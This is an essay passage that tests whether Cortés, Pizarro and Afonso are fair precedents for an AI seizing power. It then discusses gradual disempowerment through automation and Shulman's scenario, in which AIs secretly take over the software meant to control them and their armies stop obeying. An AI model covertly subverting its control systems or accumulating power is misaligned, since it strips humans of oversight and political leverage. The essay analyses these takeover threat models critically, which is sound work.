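Kokotajlo's examples need the same scrutiny as Vietnam and Afghanistan. Several readers objected that European diseases were the main cause of the conquests. He replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled Tenochtitlan, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He accepted that an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the Incas. He later read three long histories and concluded that his original argument was right.

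Kokotajlo's reply is fairly good on conquest but weaker on holding a conquered population. By most estimates, central Mexico lost more than three-quarters of its people in the century after Cortés arrived, and Spain ruled it for 300 years. Kokotajlo agrees that disease became more important later, because it left too few native people to compete with European settlers. Spain's long rule is therefore a poor precedent for an AI holding a large, healthy population, though it would be a closer one if the AI caused an epidemic.

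At the final siege of Tenochtitlan there were at least 80 local warriors for every Spaniard, so the city's fall was as much a rebellion by the Aztecs' enemies as a Spanish conquest. This weakens the claim that a tiny force defeated an empire, but supports the claim that an outsider can gain power by exploiting other people's quarrels. The modern world also has plenty of quarrels, but its governments can communicate instantly, and they know that Cortés's allies ended up under Spanish rule.

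Kokotajlo denies that he chose only convenient cases. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that someone else had done something similar around the same time, and then found Afonso. The successful prediction is a small point in his favor, but he was looking for another success, and other attempts at conquest failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed a Spanish governor in 1553, learned to fight on horseback and stayed largely independent until the 1880s. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513.

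The evidence for the conquerors' cunning may be biased as well, because much of it comes from the conquerors. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war to excuse it. Men who wanted rewards from their king also had reasons to describe luck as planning.

Kokotajlo claims only that a small force can "occasionally" conquer large parts of the world, and three cases are enough to show that. They don't show how often it happens, or that intelligence could replace the experience that, in his view, made the conquistadors so effective. He suggests that it might, but no AI has any experience of taking over a country.

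### Control that passes gradually

Control could also pass to AIs without an invasion. Companies and governments might let AIs make more of their decisions because the AIs made them faster and better. Each step could be legal and popular. People would then have no occupying army to ambush and no clear moment to start resisting.

Binder explains how this could weaken people politically. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this need has helped keep rulers accountable. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people more easily, and he writes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate" because machines would do all the work and all the fighting.

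Researchers call this kind of process gradual disempowerment. One researcher who has worked on the idea said in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that humanity could lose control either gradually in this way or quickly to a rogue AI. The same researcher thinks disempowerment ending in extinction could be more likely than not.

Shulman's main scenario, in which AIs secretly take over the software meant to control them, would also look gradual to the people living through it. He thinks the decisive loss of control might come early, without anyone noticing. An insurgency needs people who know they have an enemy, and in this scenario they would find out only when the automated armies stopped obeying.

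Before that point, people's leverage would come from ordinary politics and from their work. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues but still needed workers. In late 1978 his oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports, and he fled in January 1979. If robots had been running the wells, the strike would have been impossible. People facing a gradual loss of control would therefore have to use this leverage while they still had important jobs, and at that stage many might see little reason to.

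A slow process does give people more chances to correct mistakes than a surprise attack. If they noticed some AIs gaining too much wealth or influence, they could pass laws against it or train other AIs to replace them. Replacing them would work only if the new AIs were trustworthy, and competition between countries would make both remedies harder. Binder thinks that if one American state banned robots, the factories would move to the next, and that the same would happen between countries. By his figures, if a country waited two years while a rival of equal size automated, the rival would end up producing four times as much.
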